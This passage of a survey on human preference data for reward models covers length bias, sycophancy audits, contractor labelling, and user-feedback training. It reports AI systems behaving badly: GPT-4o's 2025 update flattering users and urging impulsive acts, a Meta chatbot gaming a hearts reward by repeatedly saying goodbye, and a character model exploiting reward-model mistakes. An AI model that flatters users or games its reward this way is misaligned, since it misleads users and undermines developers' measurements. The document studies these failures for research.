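The pairs used to train the English and multilingual models differ in language, labeling company and typical answer length, so the experiment can't show which difference explains the multilingual model's higher score. The source of the prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the code prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones, yet the preference for longer responses is strongest in the code pairs. A reward model trained on all four parts of the data scored 78.5 on RM-Bench, below both the English model (79.9)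 and the multilingual one (82.4).

Researchers have also tried statistical correction. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) measures the length, variety of vocabulary and emotional tone of both responses, then modifies the loss to make the reward model rely less on these features. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained this way on eight public datasets scored 87.8 on RewardBench. That shows the corrected model still works, but an overall score can't show how much less it relies on length. Comparing short and long versions of the same answer, as RM-Bench does, tests this more directly.

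### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants in 2023, and a common explanation is that annotators reward it. Because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response went along with it, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. On 299 examples that three researchers also judged, the grader matched their majority 92% of the time.

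The researchers applied the grader to about 42,000 interactions in which the user made a claim. The last column below excludes pairs whose responses were equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, among pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
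| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Annotators slightly prefer agreeable responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues subtract the "less agreeable" share from the "more agreeable" share and find gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. They argue that the data do not broadly teach models to flatter people, because the gap is often largest where agreement is appropriate.

Their more detailed results support this only in part. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points for users' valid factual claims and 3.4 for their invalid moral claims, which fits the argument. But it was 14.7 points for contested moral claims, where a good response would often mention the other side. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points, larger than for valid factual ones. Community Alignment was the only dataset where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response to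 an invalid moral claim, by 2.3 points.

The way Community Alignment's responses were generated may help explain the difference. One model wrote all four replies to each message, so in most pairs the replies were equally agreeable and annotators had no more flattering reply to reward. This is a form of balancing, although the builders meant to vary values, not to prevent sycophancy. The site's users and the instructions they receive also differ between the datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the responses.

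Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend, but did not test, checking how often a dataset rewards agreement with valid and invalid claims and then reweighting it before training. They tested the effect of rubric wording using an AI judge in place of human annotators. A small model trained with reward rubrics that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, emphasizing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

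### Discovering features nobody thought to test

Audits of length or sycophancy can only find biases that researchers already suspect. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early alternative that turns preference pairs into short written principles that might explain the choices. AI annotators then check how well the principles explain them.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between the two responses in each pair:

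1. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. A small neural network learns to describe each difference using about 4 of 32 possible features.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the name against other pairs.
4. The researchers estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

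They applied this method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the results concern how direct or confident a response is:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 |
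| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person | +1 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

The preference for confident answers varies across these datasets. HH-RLHF annotators and Reddit users favored directness, while PRISM's participants, who discussed values and controversial subjects, disliked both strong opinions and refusals to give an opinion. Correcting every dataset for a supposed bias toward assertiveness would therefore make some of them worse. The results don't contradict the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, because people can overlook errors in confident answers without preferring those answers overall.

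Emphasizing sustainability and eco-friendly options lowered a response's win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues list for that dataset. This feature appeared in 13% of the data. Many users had probably asked for something else, such as ideas for a trip. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to avoid eco-friendly suggestions for everyone, including the users who want them. One remedy is to learn separate weights for each annotator. When Movva and colleagues did this with a few examples per person, they predicted that person's other choices more accurately.

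The features provide about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. In 60% of 5,000 pairs with written explanations, at least one active feature matched the annotator's reason, compared with 33% for randomly selected features. However, the study measured correlations, so a feature may predict choices without causing them. It also left out questions with correct answers, so it can't show how annotators weigh style against accuracy.

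This work includes the most successful remedy described here. The strongest pattern in Arena votes was a dislike of refusals, and some voters preferred toxic answers to refusals. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find such pairs and relabeled the harmful examples. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 37% higher on the safety part of RewardBench 2, with no loss in overall performance. Relabeling overrides the voters' choices, so it suits developers who treat annotators as stand-ins for the developers' own judgment, a role Coyne calls extension.

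### Values and mistakes in released labels

Other audits examine which human values a dataset contains. In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers sorted 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF into seven categories drawn from philosophy and ethics. They then trained a classifier to sort all 338,704 chosen and rejected texts. People checked 500 of the results and found 84% correct.

In the hand-sorted sample, 37% of the texts were about finding practical information and 31% were about gaining knowledge. Only 6% were about well-being and peace, and 3% about justice and rights. The researchers worry that a model trained on so few examples about justice won't learn to handle such questions well.

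These categories describe what people talked about more than what annotators preferred. The classifier labeled knowledge as the main value in 33.84% of chosen texts and 33.71% of rejected ones, and justice as the main value in 1.76% of both. Similar percentages are expected if the topic of the conversation decides the category, because both responses in a pair continue the same conversation. In one text in the knowledge category, the answer to which branch of the military has the most personnel is "The United States military", which is not a branch.

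The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each text, or roughly 100 words. If it started from the beginning, as such models usually do, its input often included little of the final response, the only part that differs between the chosen and rejected texts. The audit therefore helps describe HH-RLHF's subject matter but provides very little evidence about the labels.

The choice of prompts also affects which reasons annotators give. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares the reasons people wrote for particular choices in HelpSteer2 with the general principles PRISM's participants described before they talked to any model. Tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. One participant named user privacy and a ban on harmful content as the most important principles, but such issues rarely arise when someone compares two ordinary answers. Developers who want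 a model to follow those principles have to either collect prompts that test them or ask people about them separately.

Some of the labels in HH-RLHF look wrong. Obi and colleagues quote an example in which a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen response played along by proposing to call women "Wombo". This label may not be a mistake, because the rejected response could have been worse. Obi and colleagues found several such cases but do not report what share of the labels they make up.

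Ambiguous labels are easier to detect than wrong ones because detecting them doesn't require an answer key. When three new people judged each of the 1,000 helpfulness pairs in the mouse-tracking study, their agreement was only 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Each original label came from one person, so many would probably have been different if someone else had judged the pair.

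## Reports from commercial labelling and from users' votes

Auditors need released labels, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots release very few. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Outsiders therefore learn about current commercial labeling largely from leaked documents, workers who talk to reporters, and the companies' own statements. This evidence is more recent than most public datasets, but it is patchy, and some of it comes from only one person.

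### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, drew on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real prompts. Contractors choose a task from a dashboard and work through three stages:

1. They read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
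2. They summarize what they believe the user wants.
3. They rate and critique a set of responses that ChatGPT generated.

Under one of the guides, an excellent response understands the user's intent, gives accurate help, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

This is much more work than choosing one of two responses. The summary may be the most useful addition, because a choice alone doesn't show whether a contractor misread the request or has different taste. If two contractors favor different responses and their summaries also differ, they probably understood the request differently. The critiques can show which fault a contractor noticed. OpenAI could also convert the ratings into preference pairs.

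The guide's description of an excellent response doesn't specify which should take priority when accuracy and warmth conflict, as in the friendly answer that gives the wrong oven temperature. OpenAI's published InstructGPT rubric included an explicit order of priorities for such cases, and the full Lily guides may too.

Contractors sometimes also see a summary of what the user has used ChatGPT for, which in some cases includes where the user lives. Most public datasets lack such summaries. A summary should help contractors judge whether a reply suits that user, but it also makes the user easier to identify.

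Many users probably don't expect anyone to read their chats, and in some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. Contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says its Privacy Filter model removes personal information first, but acknowledges that it can miss some. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human reviewers, and the company did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who switch the setting on, and said it removes account identifiers first.

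Constantin (2026) argues in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that hiding usernames doesn't settle the legal question in Europe. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient can't identify them. The ruling concerned a different case, so applying it to OpenAI is Constantin's interpretation.

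Contractors on Meta's projects have described similar problems. Four who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through the labeling platforms Outlier and Alignerr told Business Insider that users shared real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar ones for other companies (Smith, 2025, summarizing the interviews in *Fortune*).

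Removing personal details protects users but can make labels less accurate. If a filter deletes the city from a question about tenants' rights, a contractor may be unable to tell which of two answers is correct.

### Annotators who used AI or chose at random

A week after the Project Lily report, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described how some contractors avoid doing the work themselves. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the story than for others:

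| What Cox reports | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's labeling projects can include more than 10,000 contractors | An internal document |
| People who review other contractors' work may not use AI or AI-detection tools | An internal document; three contractors confirmed the ban on AI |
| Contractors have lost their jobs for using AI | Two contractors, and what another person presented as a termination letter |
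| Contractors use AI "all the time" | One contractor |
| An annotator chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response | One contractor, who had worked on models for several companies |

Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so. The ban and the removals are therefore fairly well established, but the amount of undetected use is not.

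Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and unusually fast work. The leaked rules describe detection tools as unreliable and instruct reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They also forbid reviewers from explaining their suspicions, because contractors could use the explanation to avoid detection. Without an explanation, an honest contractor will find it hard to answer the accusation.

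One clue is not enough to tell which tasks were done with AI. Suppose contractors used AI on 50 of 1,000 tasks, and a clue appears in 90% of those tasks but also in 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 45 tasks done with AI and about 48 done honestly. Checking for several independent clues, or for the same clue across many of one person's tasks, would produce far fewer false accusations.

Most of these clues, such as punctuation and vocabulary, depend on written work. If a contractor only chooses between two responses, a reviewer can judge only how quickly they chose and which response they picked. Requiring a written critique helps reviewers catch AI use, though it may also tempt contractors to use AI. Measuring agreement between contractors wouldn't solve the problem, because those who consult the same chatbot may agree more often than those who think for themselves.

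Agreement is better at catching the behavior of Cox's fourth contractor, who described either paying "zero attention to the results" and choosing randomly, or deliberately choosing the worst output. If honest annotators agree with each other on 73% of pairs, someone who chooses at random will agree with them on 50%, and someone equally perceptive who always picks the output they think is worse will agree on 27%. Fifty shared pairs would usually be enough to tell even the random chooser from an honest annotator.

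The contractor wondered how much difference the sabotage made, since hundreds of others were rating responses too. The 1 / (1 − 2e)² rule for flipped labels gives a rough answer:

| Share of labels from such annotators | Extra pairs needed if they choose at random | Extra pairs needed if they always pick the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (one of 500 equally busy annotators) | 0.4% | 0.8% |
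| 4% (one of 25) | 9% | 18% |
| 10% | 23% | 56% |

A single saboteur has little effect in a large workforce but can do serious damage in a small team, like the group that did most of Anthropic's early labeling. The calculation assumes that saboteurs get the same mix of pairs as everyone else. If a saboteur labeled most of the pairs on a specialist subject, the damage there would be much greater.

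### Guidelines for Meta's AI characters

Companies sometimes publish their labeling process. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators either read a finished conversation and judged the last reply, or chatted with a character and judged each reply as it came. They ranked the two replies in each pair by how engaging they were, answered questions about quality and sometimes rewrote bad replies.

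The questions changed as new problems appeared, but they always included whether the reply refused a harmless request and whether it repeated a stock phrase. In a separate task, annotators mildly challenged a character to see whether it would stay in its role. If both replies failed, the annotator wrote a better one, so the work included writing as well as choosing, as it did at OpenAI.

Nie and colleagues also filtered the pairs by how much the two responses differed in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to rely on such features. This means the rubric is not the only control on style, but the filter also discards some pairs where the longer response may have been better.

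Even when the researchers removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying emojis from earlier in the conversation. A builder who finds an unwanted habit in a trained model therefore has reason to check the prompts as well as the preference labels.

The project also tested whether paying for several labels per pair is worthwhile. Three annotators judged each pair in a sample of user conversations, and the researchers trained reward models on different versions of the labels. The table shows how often one type of reward model predicted the annotators' choices:

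| Training labels | Test on one random label per pair | Test on pairs with unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on one label per pair worked as well as training only on unanimous pairs, which supports the theoretical case for spending a labeling budget on more pairs rather than repeated labels. Repeated labels mattered much more for testing, because so many single labels were noisy that they almost hid the improvement from training. However, people tend to agree on easy pairs, so testing on unanimous pairs can't show whether training helped with close ones. Nie and colleagues also warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgments about what is engaging.

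Labels went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 23, 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of choices about finished conversations in the September batch, but only 57.2% in the October batch. For live conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about chance. Training on October's labels raised October accuracy to 72.1% for finished conversations and 64.4% for live ones, and changed September accuracy little. The researchers had deliberately kept the guidelines nearly constant, and they credit this with making the old and new labels compatible.

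### Thumbs, hearts and the April 2025 rollback

People who use a chatbot also give feedback on it, with no rubric and no training. Some products let users pick the better of two replies, while others have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which rate a single reply and so don't create a preference pair. According to Lambert, some companies train on this feedback and others use it only to compare models. In an example from his own use of ChatGPT, the two replies were so similar that a choice between them would have meant little.

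OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, shows how user feedback can go wrong. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favor agreeable replies, so it probably made the sycophancy worse.

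OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. Its automatic tests also looked good, but none of its launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company launched the update because of the user results and later called that "the wrong call".

OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user's choice between two replies is also short-term feedback. A user who asks whether to quit a job judges the advice before following it, and may prefer encouragement that turns out badly.

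OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. An experiment at Meta isolates the effect of user feedback better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, a reaction that users of the Meta AI chatbot give to about 0.1% of its messages. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had. All three were also rewarded for safety and helpfulness, and the helpfulness reward model was trained on paid annotators' pairwise choices. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

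| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. The chatbot gained the extra hearts partly by becoming more cheerful and partly by trying to end conversations. Users often give a heart when saying goodbye, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained hardest on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing nonsense. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

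The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not from new human judgments, so the 16% drop is only a rough measure of harm. The increase in goodbyes is easier to interpret, because no reasonable rubric would reward a chatbot for ending a conversation early.

Nie and colleagues found related problems with thumbs-up reactions. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but did give one to the answer that followed, so a model trained on these reactions learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. The researchers therefore relied mainly on annotators' pairwise choices and used the reactions only as an extra score when selecting replies for training.

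Pairwise choices avoid some of these errors because both replies answer the same message. If the user is about to leave, that affects both replies equally. Replies compared by their hearts come from different conversations, where the user's mood or the timing may influence whether they give a heart more than the reply does.

### Votes on Arena

Arena's users compare two responses to the same message and can also vote that both are bad. Sacra's *Free Layer Powers Arena's Commercial Engine* reports 82 million votes in total and 10 million visitors a month. Released datasets are far smaller. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) uses one with 57,477 judgments of 64 models, which is near the bottom of the supposedly typical range of 50,000 to 500,000.

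Arena's votes are useful for studying whether people's standards change, because some of its models stayed the same for more than a year. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes on such models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in each of 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner did not change.

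Chen and colleagues conclude that voters became harder to satisfy as they got used to better AI. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The change persisted when the researchers controlled for language, difficulty and subject, though harder prompts might explain part of it. They identified voters by their internet addresses, which several people can share, so the evidence about individuals is less exact than the evidence for the overall trend.

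This is a strong argument for asking which response is better instead of whether a response is good. It also matters for datasets like NVIDIA's, which drop a pair if an annotator rejects both responses. If paid annotators' standards rose in the same way, a long project would gradually discard more pairs of unchanged quality. Builders can check for this by including some of the same responses throughout the project. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models in this way, which reduced the average monthly trend from 1.40 points to 0.19.

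A stable preference can still be a preference for style. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's version of Arena. They estimated how features of a response were related to its chance of winning, after adjusting for which model wrote it and for the other features:

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
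|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects are small for a single vote but can matter when models are closely matched. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all the measured features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and one heavily formatted model fell 48 places. However, the adjusted ranking was not clearly closer to other measures of ability. Adjusting for style can also remove some real differences in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

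An average ranking also hides differences between voters. *SlopBench* (2026) describes an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 arena voters. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, another scoring method. People's preferences can't depend on the scoring method, so much of the apparent disagreement may come from ranking many models with too few votes from each person.

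One score per model may not be enough to describe users' votes, even when there are millions of them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that votes between similar models don't fit the scores that describe the rest of the ranking. It also notes that Arena's founders had found its votes agreed with expert judgments, so the scores can still be a reasonable guide to which models are better overall.

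Developers also have an incentive to publish only their best scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 models on Arena before it released Llama 4. Arena let some companies test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high through luck alone. The models presumably did differ, so part of the winner's lead may have been real, and new votes on the released model could correct the part due to luck.

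Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on Arena Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. That benchmark uses prompts from Arena, so the gain shows that a model can learn to please Arena's voters, but not that it improves at other tasks.

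Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena disputes some of their claims. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, because users prefer this. It also says in its policy that it reweights votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for how often a model appears, but not for the advantage of having more data to train on or of choosing which scores to publish.

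### What users and annotators each notice

Users know what they meant by a prompt, and they also bring requests that paid projects often miss. In Meta's heart experiment, some of the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, whereas NVIDIA's annotators skipped requests for medical or legal advice. Arena, which has also called itself LMArena, describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Because they choose to take part, they are not a representative sample of the public either.

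Companies can also observe what users do afterward, which an annotator who never meets the user cannot report. Han and colleagues found that people whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts.

Paid annotators are more useful than users' votes when a good answer is unwelcome. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped Han and colleagues, so they relied on a separate safety reward model trained on experts' labels. Annotators with time and a rubric can also check facts, reward clarifying questions and mark down flattery, as OpenAI's contractors now do.

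Annotators can predict fairly well what users will like if a company asks them to judge that. Meta's annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and seven of the eight versions that Nie and colleagues tested after the public launch increased use of the characters. Other changes, such as letting characters generate images, contributed to the increases.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations but in only 43.7% of those based on internal conversations, and one measure of use fell by 2.9%. The researchers now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning that the chatbot is exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Their test measures how much people use a chatbot, which doesn't show whether they are better off. For example, the sycophantic GPT-4o update had also done well with users.

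## Experiments that compare human labels with AI labels

A person needs several minutes to compare two long answers, while a language model needs seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. Many teams therefore use AI feedback. They give a model the prompt, both responses and a short description of a good answer, and record its choice as the label. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from customer service, where the model should favor replies that are courteous, clear and concise. It also lists cost, scale and consistency as reasons to use models instead of people. A model can also rate each response separately. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a judge model scores responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers used it instead of human annotators partly to make their experiments reproducible.

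### Steady labels and correct labels

Consistent labels can still be poor. For example, copies of a program that always picked the longer response would agree perfectly with one another.

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistent AI labels are. Three PhD students and six language models judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers. Each model scored both answers for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, then again with the order swapped, and the researchers averaged the two sets of scores. Some of the models' consistency therefore comes from this averaging, since each student judged a pair only once.

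| Who is compared | Average agreement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 78% | 77% to 80% |
| A person and a model | 83% | 74% to 90% |
| Two models | 93% | 90% to 96% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. The middle row supports this conclusion, because people agreed with the models slightly more often than with each other. The formula that estimates accuracy from agreement gives an accuracy of 88% for the students and 96% for the models. If their errors were independent, a student and a model would agree on about 85% of pairs, which is close to the observed 83%. So there is no sign of a large bias that the models share and the students lack.

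This comparison can't detect mistakes that all the labelers make. The prompts covered 724 university subjects, but all three students specialized in computer science, so they and all six models could have missed a confident error about law or geology.

### The same budget spent on people or on models

Most comparisons of human and AI labels use equal numbers of pairs, although human labels cost far more. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the two at equal cost.

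In their AI data, models generated the text as well as the labels. An 8-billion-parameter model simulated users with randomly chosen personas, wrote the conversations and produced two final replies to each. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged every pair 32 times in random order, and the majority judgment became the label. For summarization, the smaller model wrote Reddit-style posts and two summaries of each.

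The researchers priced a human pair at $1.30. This is an estimate from a different dataset, for which crowdworkers received at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization, at commercial rates for running the models. These prices buy very different amounts of data:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
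|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Judging accounted for about 99% of the cost of the synthetic data because each pair received 32 votes. With a single vote, a helpfulness pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent. The AI labels were also not fully consistent, since 8% to 12% of the votes went against the judge's own majority.

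Banerjee and colleagues trained Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, then applied DPO to the pairs. The human data for helpfulness came from HelpSteer3-Preference, HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), whose preferences are inferred from Reddit scores. For summarization, it came from OpenAI's comparisons. They measured how often an AI judge preferred a trained model's answer to a reference answer, using 2,048 prompts for each task.

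Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then stopped helping. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. This suggests that counting unfinished answers could be an easy way to spot overtraining.

HelpSteer3 data did little at first but kept improving the models as the budget grew. At $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. At every budget tested with both kinds of data, the synthetic data did at least as well as any human source. This is unsurprising at low budgets, because $1,000 bought only 769 human pairs, and reward models needed about 2,000 in the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

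On summarization, training on human data never matched the win rates from training on synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, returned to its starting level after about 6,000, and reached 53% after 12,000.

Training on SHP gave the worst results, with all three models scoring below their untrained baselines on helpfulness. In SHP, a Reddit comment counts as preferred if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. But jokes and visibility also raise a comment's score, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Banerjee and colleagues kept only four question-and-answer forums, required large differences in score and used one pair per post, but these filters did not close the gap. HelpSteer3's annotators compared assistant responses under explicit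 guidelines. The contrast between the two datasets is good evidence that "human data" is too broad a category to be useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the responses differed too.

The researchers assumed a low price for human data, which makes the case for synthetic data look weaker than it is. They priced 10,000 pairs at $13,000 and varied the price only between $1.00 and $1.60 a pair. HelpSteer3 has at least three labels per pair, so at the earlier estimate of $4.67 to $15 a label, 10,000 pairs would cost $140,000 to $450,000.

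Other parts of the design favored synthetic data. The synthetic helpfulness conversations imitated HH-RLHF in length and number of turns, and the test prompts came from the same dataset. HelpSteer3's examples were nearly six times as long on average. These similarities to HH-RLHF can't fully explain the results, because HH-RLHF's own human pairs did worse than HelpSteer3's. An AI judge also scored the results, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the AI judge that labeled the synthetic pairs. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task and agreed with the scoring judge 66% to 78% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. With so few comparisons, each figure could be off by more than 10 points.

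The experiment therefore compares two ways of obtaining a whole dataset, so it does not show that a model labels a given pair better than a person does.

### Choosing which pairs people label

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing human and synthetic pairs. They spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs, but synthetic pairs are so cheap that they still made up 57% to 87% of the helpfulness mixtures. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone. Other researchers have had more success by carefully choosing which pairs people label, an idea that also motivated the project behind MultiPref.

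Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find the labels that an AI annotator had probably gotten wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. A large gap in favor of the chosen response suggests that the label is right, and a small or negative gap suggests a mistake.
3. The pairs with the most negative gaps are probably mislabeled, so the researchers simply reverse them. People label the next most doubtful ones.
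4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The cycle then starts again.

The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the final model to a version without preference training.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | OpenAI's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
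| AI, plus human labels for selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In the two mixed rows, humans labeled 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of the summaries. Deliberately choosing which pairs they labeled clearly worked better than picking pairs at random.

However, the researchers collected no new human labels for this experiment. When the method called for a human label, they looked it up in the existing dataset, which they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on the original human choices and reversed every label that contradicted its prediction, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those for the summaries. The resulting labels were therefore unusually easy for a reward model to predict. With the original labels, the human-only model won just 51.0% of its HH-RLHF comparisons. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works when real annotators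 label the difficult pairs, where they are most likely to disagree.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the largest project that mixes human and AI labels. The researchers gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, annotators carefully checked a small set of pairs. Whenever the current reward model got one of these wrong, the researchers searched the pool for similar pairs. Several language models then labeled the new pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt. This stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. In the second stage, reward models and language models alone checked the remaining pairs. One of the reward models was trained only on human-checked data.

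People checked only part of the first million pairs, so human-checked pairs make up less than 4% of the final dataset. The best 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the strongest earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Style also misled the new model much less often. On the RM-Bench pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style, it scored 86.5, compared with 54.0 for the earlier model.

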